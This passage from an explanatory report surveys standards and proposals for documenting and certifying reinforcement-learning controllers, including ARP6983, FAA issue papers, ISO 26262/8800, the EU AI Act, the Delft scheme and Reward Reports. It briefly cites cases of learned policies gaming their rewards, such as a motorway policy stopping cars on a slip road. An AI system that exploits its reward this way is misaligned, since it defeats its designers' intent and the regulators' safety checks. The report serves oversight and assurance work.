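The list is a general introduction, so Issue 03 may well go further. A regulator who relied on the list alone could question the delivery vehicle's developers at length and still not learn that the vehicle loses 10 points for a collision.

### The draft industry standard

Aircraft manufacturers usually show compliance by following an industry standard that both American and European regulators accept, such as DO-178C. Two standards organisations, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one for machine learning. The draft is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

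The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's standard ARP6983 / ED-324 will not cover reinforcement learning. It will cover only supervised models that do not change in service, at development assurance level C and below, according to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA in August 2025. At level C, a malfunction could noticeably reduce safety margins or increase the crew's workload, but should not have hazardous or catastrophic effects. Developers cannot use the standard for a function that the hazard assessment puts at level A or B. Adding reinforcement learning to the standard would therefore not be enough to admit a controller whose failure could crash the aircraft.

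ED-324 is behind schedule. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. *WG-114*, the committee's page on the EUROCAE website, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. It also lists a separate report, due on 30 June 2027, that identifies where the standard falls short for reinforcement learning. Somebody will still have to write the missing requirements, get them through ballots at both SAE and EUROCAE, and persuade regulators to accept them.

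The draft follows much the same W-shaped process as EASA's guidance, beginning with requirements and continuing through data, training and verification. The committee's presentation equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds. This is reasonable for a runway detector if the threshold applies to the errors that matter. Bora's humanoid shows the danger of this approach for a controller, because a threshold on any of its logged statistics would have favoured the policy with the twisted waist.

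According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, both regulators have reservations about the draft. EASA worries that it will arrive too late to support the new European rules. The FAA's objection is more relevant to early assurance, because the FAA thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on the system that goes into service.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before it writes general rules. When an applicant proposes something that existing rules do not cover, the applicant and the FAA can agree in an issue paper on what evidence will be enough. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap recommends starting with low-criticality functions. It also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA plans to approve learned systems first.

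An early test case was Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. The pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion, so the function is only at level D. Collins gave the FAA test results and descriptions of the neural network, its operating domain, and its training data and procedure. The FAA agreed on a means of compliance and recorded it in an approved issue paper. This account comes partly from the applicant, since Cofer, one of its three authors, works for Collins.

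The FAA emphasizes the finished system, but in this case it also looked at how the developer had trained the network. The case is a limited precedent for reinforcement learning because the network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers can compare it with the original, as they can with the networks that copy the ACAS Xu tables.

Bezzecchi and colleagues also list six characteristics that the FAA expects applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence. Some would apply easily to a learned controller. One is sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. A tester could measure it by adding noise to a drone's sensor readings.

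Others would need rewriting. The FAA defines precision as agreement with the expected output in the data, but the delivery vehicle has no expected wheel speeds. Its definition of unintended behaviour is more troublesome because it covers only what a model does with inputs outside its operating domain, and everything the model does inside the domain counts as intended. The motorway policy in the study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt stopped cars on the slip road in the kind of traffic it had trained on, so the FAA's definition would count this as intended behaviour, although none of the designers intended it. A regulator could still reject the policy if it failed a written requirement on journey times.

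Case-by-case agreements suit a new technology because the evidence can fit the project, but they make it hard for the next applicant to predict what the FAA will want. Manufacturers of new types of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, have complained to Congress about a lack of certification standards. Mondaq's *Congress Seeks To Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (2026) describes a bill that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process and to specify when a manufacturer must submit an issue paper. A Senate committee passed an amended version on 22 July 2026. The bill concerns air taxis and similar aircraft rather than AI, but a learned controller on such an aircraft would go through the same process.

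### Road vehicles

Carmakers work with several standards that deal with different causes of accidents.

| Document | Date | What developers must provide |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 | Safety requirements derived from a hazard analysis, and a safety case |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Evidence that the intended function is safe when no part has failed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | December 2024 | Safety requirements, data and test evidence for AI components, and an assurance argument |
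| UL 4600 | First edition 2020, third edition 2023 | A safety case for the whole automated vehicle |
| UN Regulation 157 | In force since 2021 | Safety documents for audit, and a car for track and road tests |

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a steering motor that jams or a program with a coding error. Engineers assess each hazard by its severity, how often drivers are exposed to it and how easily they could control the car. The result determines how rigorous the development must be. The standard has no provisions on reward functions because it was written for hand-coded software.

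ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality. For example, a car may brake hard because its camera mistakes a picture of a cyclist on the back of a van for a real cyclist, although every part is working as designed. Developers look for conditions that trigger such behaviour, then try to reduce both known and undiscovered hazardous scenarios. The standard also covers specification gaps, which could lead a car to learn to treat road markings as its goal, or to drive too fast because its reward undervalued safety. Engineers following the standard would look for the dangerous behaviour, but they could find it by testing without examining the reward.

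ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI components. ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) faster than a full standard and with less consensus. Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026) explains that developers must define the conditions in which the component is safe and show that the vehicle enforces those limits while driving. They must also justify the quality and origin of the training data and provide evidence that the system behaves safely across a representative range of real conditions.

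This calls for evidence about training as well as requirements and tests. It is easier to apply to a pedestrian detector than to a learned driving policy, whose training data depends on the simulator and the reward. To explain fully where that data came from, a developer would have to describe both.

According to Embedded Computing Design, ISO 26262 is based on the assumption that software always produces the same output from the same input. A trained network with fixed weights usually meets this assumption, as the delivery vehicle's does, although the magazine says that machine learning breaks it.

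UL 4600 is the most explicit of the five about assurance cases. It lists topics that the case has to address and pitfalls to consider, and it calls for an independent assessment. It does not prescribe a design or a minimum number of test miles. The developer chooses the evidence, so the case could include a comparison between the reward and the safety requirements. A weak developer could also cover the same topic with a few general sentences, and the assessor would then have to judge whether they were enough.

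Under UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, an approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety documents before track and road tests. A broader draft regulation on automated driving systems, which a UN working group approved in January 2026, relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of cars in service. Neither regulation specifies how to train a driving policy. Both require manufacturers to start gathering evidence during development, but a manufacturer could comply without discussing the size of a collision penalty.

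### Industrial machines

Much industrial safety engineering builds on IEC 61508, whose second edition dates from 2010. Engineers identify the functions that control a hazard, such as stopping a robot when someone opens a gate. They assign each function a safety integrity level from 1 to 4 and apply stricter methods at higher levels. An assessor with some independence from the project then judges whether the result is safe. The standard requires engineers to specify requirements early and keep extensive records of development, but it has no section on reward functions. It mentions artificial intelligence (AI) in only a few places, where it advises against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4.

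A learned controller does not always have to meet those levels. If a separate, conventional system stops the warehouse robot whenever a person comes close, IEC 61508 applies mainly to that system. The learned controller can then be far less dependable, as long as it cannot disable or mislead the separate system. Companies therefore have a strong practical reason to build the kind of run-time protection that Hobbs and colleagues describe.

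ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, covers AI that might form part of a safety function. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for the first class, which might include a network small enough for engineers to analyse completely. Those standards are not enough for the second class, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and find other methods to show that it has them. No adequate set of methods is known for the third class. The report also distinguishes AI that makes decisions within a safety function from AI that engineers have separated from the function so that it cannot interfere.

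The report is unusual among these documents in discussing reward hacking by name, along with safe exploration, the problem of letting a system try new actions without causing harm. But it is a technical report, so it provides information and sets no requirements. The ISO/IEC 22440 series is intended to extend this work, with one part for requirements and others for guidance and examples.

From 20 January 2027, machines sold in the European Union will also have to comply with a new Machinery Regulation. It requires an outside body to assess certain safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". A controller that continues to learn on the factory floor clearly fits that description. It is less clear whether a policy whose weights are frozen before sale does, because its behaviour evolved during training but will not evolve further. A manufacturer that wants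 to avoid an outside assessment has a reason to prefer the narrower reading, which excludes frozen policies.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to requiring developers to disclose a reward. Providers of high-risk AI systems must prepare technical documentation before they put a system on the market. Under Annex IV, the design specifications in this documentation must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and the relevance of the different parameters. The provider must also explain the main design choices, the reasons and assumptions behind them, and any trade-offs made to comply with the Act.

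A regulator could reasonably take this to include the reward function, since a learning algorithm optimises nothing else. For the delivery vehicle, the documentation would then give the progress term and both penalties, and explain why a collision is penalised as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone. But the wording also allows the provider to write only that the vehicle is designed to optimise for fast and safe delivery. That would be an honest description of what the designers hoped for, but it would leave out the reward function.

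Annex IV also requires a description of the development methods and, where relevant, the training techniques and datasets, as well as test reports dated and signed by a responsible person. It does not require an assurance case, so a provider does not have to set out a structured argument that connects the reward to the requirements and the test results to a conclusion about safety.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed these duties. According to the Council of the EU, most provisions on high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European safety laws already regulate.

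The Act is the one legal text that requires developers to document what a system optimises for, but it does not apply directly to most of the vehicles and robots that engineers train by reinforcement learning. Cars and aircraft are under separate legislation, and the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to separate rules as well. A learned controller that keeps the pressure in a public water network within safe limits could be high-risk under the Act, and its provider would then have to follow Annex IV.

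It may still affect them indirectly. Article 108 of the Act requires lawmakers to take its requirements for high-risk systems, including the duty to prepare technical documentation, into account when they write certain aviation rules. EASA drafted its 2025 proposal in response to that part of the Act. If the agency carries the item on optimisation into its rules for reinforcement learning, it will have to decide whether a sentence about the system's purpose is enough or applicants must submit the formula.

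## What should the documentation for a regulator contain?

Current rules do little to help a regulator who wants more than one sentence about what a controller optimises. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. *NovaFabric* (2026) observes that the Act, like several comparable rules, specifies what evidence must exist but not its technical format. EASA's guidance on reinforcement learning is still a draft. Researchers have proposed more detailed documents, but no law requires their use.

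### The Delft certification scheme

*Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposes a scheme with four levels, based on how far the software acts without a human operator and the worst consequence its developers can foresee. At level D, a failure reduces safety margins but the operator can compensate. At level C, it could injure a few people, at B it could kill, and at A it could kill many. Applicants must meet the requirements of their level and all lower levels, and if in doubt they must assume the higher level.

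| Subject | Level D | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm (neural networks) | Show successful examples from expected use | Show examples that represent the whole range of use | Use the policy only in combinations of state and action already tested | As for B |
| Training environment | Declare that it fairly represents real use | Prove a good degree of similarity | Also represent and test the main uncertainties | Train in real or high-fidelity conditions and cover all uncertainties |
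| Agent (the machine under control) | Declare that the training version is a fair representation | Support this with examples | Use a highly faithful model and detect abnormal performance | Train with real data from the machine |
| Actions | Show that the policy takes no forbidden action in common states | Also analyse sequences of actions | Also show that it never enters a temporary bad state | Add safeguards and contingency plans |
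| Hazards | Declare that the policy is robust after a fair number of tests | Test extensively over the expected range | Add safeguards against rare events | Test worst cases and predict future hazards |

The row on actions mentions temporary bad states because a learning algorithm may accept a bad state now to reach a better one later. For example, an aircraft might pass too close to another to save time.

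Ribeiro and colleagues set no thresholds for words such as "fair" and "good". The simulator in the J-turn study predicted how far the car turned but not how much it rolled, and two assessors could reasonably disagree about whether that is a good degree of similarity. The restriction to tested combinations is also hard to apply literally, because the delivery vehicle's 48 range readings vary continuously and it will almost never meet exactly the same state twice. Somebody would have to decide how close to a tested state is close enough.

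The scheme has no table of requirements for the reward function. Applicants must submit the usual software documents, such as plans, source code and problem reports, plus three kinds of file specific to reinforcement learning:

- the policy itself, including the network's weights, structure and training settings, and sometimes the critic and stored training data
- the code, tests and analysis for the simulated training conditions
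- an analysis of how long the policy takes to respond to a new state.

In most reinforcement learning software, the simulated environment also calculates the reward, so the second group would probably include the formula, but the applicant would not have to explain it. The motorway policy that held cars on the slip road might well have passed, since stopping a car is not normally a forbidden action.

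Ribeiro and colleagues presented the scheme as a starting point and planned to try it on applications near the end of development. A trial would show whether applicants can meet the requirements and whether assessors interpret them the same way.

### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) starts from the objective. Its template has six sections, covering the system's basic details, what it optimises, whom it affects, how it works, how the designers evaluated it, and how they will maintain it. Designers must explain how they scaled the terms of the reward against each other. They also list the measures they monitor but left out of the reward, known cases of reward hacking in the field, and any settings with a surprisingly strong effect, such as the curriculum. In the final section, they set a date for the next review, name events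 that should trigger an earlier one, and log every change.

One of their worked examples is MovieLens, a film recommendation website. It uses supervised learning, but Gilbert and colleagues treat its ranking formula as a reward:

score = 0.9 × predicted rating + 0.1 × recent popularity

Both quantities are ranks, scaled from 0 to 1. A film with a rating rank of 0.90 and no recent popularity scores 0.81. A film with a rating rank of 0.85 and a popularity rank of 0.50 scores 0.815, so it appears higher on the page. Before version 4.0, in November 2014, the formula used only the rating, so the first film would have appeared higher.

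The only reason the report gives for these weights is that evidence showed the mixture improved user satisfaction, and it provides no figures. Its change log covers 1997 to 2015 and includes a new discussion forum and a new source of film posters. But the entry for version 4.0 does not mention that popularity had become part of the formula, which is disclosed only in another section. If the template's designers can leave a change of objective out of the log, a busy engineer can too, so having software add such entries automatically would be safer.

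Another example covers MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, whose full code is not public. The entry on engineering tricks is "Not documented", and the entry on limitations is blank. In an application to a regulator, gaps like these would at least show the reviewer what to ask for.

Reward Reports suit chatbots and recommendation systems better than machines that can collide with people. The template has a question about safety standards and another about the reward, but no entry linking a particular hazard to a particular penalty.

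Reward Reports have had some use in teaching, including in Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course*. The project page acknowledges many open questions about how the framework applies to different uses. Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023), in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, conclude that the reports cannot yet track a system's performance over time. None of these sources mentions a regulator that has asked for a Reward Report.

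### An illustrative record

The two proposals complement each other because the Delft scheme covers the machine and its hazards, while Reward Reports cover the objective. A regulator could connect them with a short record for each safety requirement. The example below, whose details are all invented, concerns the warehouse robot that can take a short route through a busy aisle or a longer one around the edge.

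| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The robot is too close to a person to stop in time. |
| Requirement | No more than one delivery in 200 may involve a collision. |
| Specification | P≤0.005 [F collision] for each delivery, where any contact with a person counts as a collision. |
| Reward term | −1,000 for a collision and −1 for each step (reward version 3). |
| Reason for the weight | The busy aisle saves 15 steps and adds 1.9 percentage points of collision risk. The penalty must therefore exceed 15 / 0.019, or about 789 (layout 1). |
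| Training conditions | Simulator version 12, layout 1, dry floors. |
| Test result | 3 collisions in 3,000 simulated deliveries with the monitor switched off, which gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.26 per cent (policy version 5, layout 1). |
| Run-time monitor | Brakes before the stopping distance exceeds the clear distance ahead. Assumes a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared. |
| Owner | The lead safety engineer, who must sign any change. |

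Agogino and colleagues define evidence as something produced during development, together with a verifiable statement about it. A file containing the reward code therefore needs such a statement to count as evidence. One example is that the penalty exceeds 789, which a reviewer can check by repeating the calculation.

### How a reviewer finds a missing link

A reviewer can start with a hazard and look for empty entries. In the drone study by Senczyszyn and colleagues, for example, the reward entry for minimum distance is empty. An empty reward entry is acceptable if a shield or monitor enforces the requirement, but the study described neither.

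The reviewer should also trace each reward term in the code back to the documentation. Suppose the warehouse robot's reward includes an undocumented bonus of 0.2 for every step near the centre of the aisle. An engineer may have added it to speed up learning. The reviewer then needs to know whether the bonus has the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged, or rewards the robot for lingering in the aisle.

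Other problems appear only when the reviewer compares entries. Suppose the warehouse has since installed the new shelves that make a penalty of 1,000 too small. The record is complete, but the reason for the weight, the training conditions and the test result all refer to layout 1, which predates the shelves. The record also lists only dry floors, so if rain gets in at the loading bay, somebody needs to test both the policy and the monitor's assumed deceleration on a wet floor.

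Software can do some of this checking. *Reward Engine* (2026) describes a system for language-model agents in which every published criterion has at least one test. The system keeps a separate list of obligations it cannot connect to a criterion and marks them as unknown. A similar program for controllers could list every requirement without a test and every reward term without a requirement, but a person would still have to judge whether each test was good.

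The entries should come from the code that ran. Imrie and colleagues printed their collision penalty with the wrong sign, and a record copied from the paper would have repeated the mistake. Training software may also alter the reward before the learning algorithm receives it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) therefore treats thresholds and normalisation as parts of the reward function and recommends keeping versions of them. Suppose the warehouse robot's training software replaces every reward below −100 with −100 to keep learning stable. The formula still contains a penalty of 1,000, but the algorithm learns from a penalty of 100, far below the 789 that the robot needs.

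### What happens when something changes

A reviewer cannot dismiss a change to a reward weight because it looks small, since its effect can be out of proportion to its size. In layout 1, an engineer who lowers the collision penalty from 1,000 to 800 and retrains the robot should see no difference, because the longer route still has the lower expected penalty. At 700, the busy aisle has the lower expected penalty, and the collision rate rises from 0.1 to 2 per cent.

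Retraining can produce a different policy even if the reward stays the same. Reusing the same random seed may not prevent this, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order on each run. Developers therefore need to keep the trained weights, along with the versions of the reward, simulator, settings and starting network that produced them. *RoboLineage* (2026) makes this a design principle for robots, requiring each policy to retain the evidence and data rules behind it. Developers can identify each file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file.

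Ribeiro and colleagues specify what a developer must do after an update:

| Level | Requirement after an update |
|---|---|
| D | Declare that the update will not impair existing functions. |
| C | Test robustness extensively over the expected range of operation. |
| B | Apply for a new certification after retraining. Extra training for new situations can have its own certification if it demonstrably leaves existing behaviour unchanged. |
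| A | Apply for a new certification after any change to the model. |

Their list of possible changes includes new inputs, outputs, algorithms and training settings, but not a new reward. A new penalty has no effect on a finished policy until somebody retrains it, so changing the penalty would presumably count as retraining and require a new certification at levels B and A. At level D, a declaration would be enough, but a developer who lowered the penalty to 700 could make an incorrect declaration in good faith.

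The exception at level B is hard to use, because training a neural network on new situations can change its behaviour in old ones. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (2024), a study of simulated aircraft operations, reports that training required careful tuning to avoid catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier skill while learning a new one. Developers could leave the certified network unchanged and train a second one for the new situations, but they would then have to justify the rule for switching between them.

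If every retraining requires a new certification, developers may also put off correcting known faults. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that a single assessment before deployment is poorly suited to systems that change. It recommends linking each safety claim to its evidence and to the assumptions that keep the evidence valid. This would limit how much work a developer has to repeat. If the collision penalty changes, the hazard analysis and the proof of the braking monitor still hold, but all the tests of the old policy are out of date. If the robot gets weaker brakes instead, the engineers must revise the monitor and the simulator, then test the robot again.

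### The cost of keeping records

Neither Ribeiro and colleagues nor Gilbert and colleagues estimate what their proposals would cost. Filling in the illustrative record should take fairly little work, because a careful developer already has the reward code, training settings and test results. Validating a simulator or testing a policy in every approved layout takes much more work, but a developer who makes a serious safety claim needs to do it anyway.

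Storage can be a problem. The simulated aircraft study trained its agents on more than 798 million operations and 266 million hours of flight. Logging one entry per second of flight would produce nearly a trillion entries. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, recommends logging every evaluation run in full but only a sample of training runs when there are too many to store. It also recommends logging each component of the reward separately, so that engineers can see which one a model has exploited. The same approach would work for a controller.

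Regulators can also scale the effort to the risk. This is the purpose of the four Delft levels, and EASA describes its own approach as risk-based. A robot that can only damage cardboard boxes does not need the same file as one that lifts heavy loads above people. But the lowest Delft level relies heavily on declarations, which a developer can write without evidence. Even a low-risk controller should come with its requirements, its reward and a test result, since these take little effort to supply.

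### Protecting trade secrets

A developer may not want competitors to see its reward function or simulator. European vehicle regulators have dealt with a similar concern about emission controls. Under *Commission Regulation (EU) No 582/2011* (2011), manufacturers of heavy vehicles divide their documents into two packages. Interested parties may obtain the formal package on request, while the extended package stays strictly confidential.

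ClientEarth's *European Commission legal analysis on the obligation to disclose* explains what the extended package contains under a related regulation. In it, manufacturers describe any way the vehicle adjusts its emission controls, why it does so, and how this affects real-world emissions. An approval authority can then check for defeat devices, which reduce emission control. Such an adjustment, like a penalty in a reward function, may be hard to interpret without the designer's explanation.

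Confidentiality is still disputed under this arrangement. In 2018 the European Commission removed the confidentiality clause from that regulation, and some member states feared that public access would expose proprietary information. The new wording required the approval authority to date the package and keep it for at least ten years. The Commission's draft annex to the later Euro 7 rules makes the extended package strictly confidential and allows the manufacturer to keep it.

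A regulator of learned controllers could publish the requirements, operating limits and test results, and inspect the reward, simulator and training records in confidence. If the manufacturer keeps the confidential files, the regulator could hold their hashes and later check that nobody had altered them. The hashes would not prove that the files were accurate in the first place. *NovaFabric* acknowledges the same limit in its system of sealed records, whose users must still trust the software that captured the data and the key that signed it.

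### Paperwork and behaviour

A stronger objection is that a dangerous policy can have good documentation. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had a correct reward, which its developers could have documented perfectly. High training scores don't show that a policy is safe either, since they also rise when a model exploits its reward, as *What Broke & Why* points out.

Documents therefore need to be combined with tests the developers have not seen, like those in AMLAS-RL's verification plan. For the warehouse robot, an independent team could choose several permitted layouts and run 598 deliveries. Completing them all without a collision would support the limit of one in 200 with 95 per cent confidence for that mix of layouts, without relying on the developers' figures.

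The record can also include the results the developers expect, if they write them down before independent tests begin. Gilbert and colleagues similarly want designers to document what they expect from a learning algorithm and what evidence would challenge those expectations. If the developers predict a collision rate below 0.3 per cent on wet floors and the testers find 3 per cent, the regulator learns that the robot is unsafe there and that its developers do not understand it well.

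### Who will read it?

Regulators may not have enough qualified people to read all this documentation. Mehta and colleagues compare AI documentation with the environmental impact statements that US agencies have had to prepare since 1970. One statement from 2020 records about 59,000 public comments, and agencies rarely have the staff to handle that many. Mehta and colleagues say that in practice the statements often served to justify projects instead of holding anyone accountable for their effects.

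They find similar weaknesses in government forms for algorithms. A Canadian questionnaire relies largely on yes-or-no answers and asks little about why a system might cause harm, so completing it may become a formality. China requires companies to explain their design choices in short written answers. Two researchers examined a partly disclosed filing for the social network Weibo and found it so general that someone with no knowledge of the algorithm could have guessed its contents.

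For a first review, a page per requirement is more practical than a full set of files. The larger files should still be available for when something looks wrong. The Delft file list, for example, includes every weight in the network, but a reviewer cannot learn much by reading millions of numbers. The weights are useful mainly for running the policy and confirming which version the developer tested.

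A regulator could use software to check that every entry is present and that the versions match, then have an expert examine a sample of the records closely. Suppose a controller has 50 records and five contain a serious flaw that the software cannot detect. An expert who picks ten records at random has about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the five. With 20 records, the chance rises to about 93 per cent. The expert should read every record for hazards that could kill someone, because a random sample can easily miss a single flawed record.
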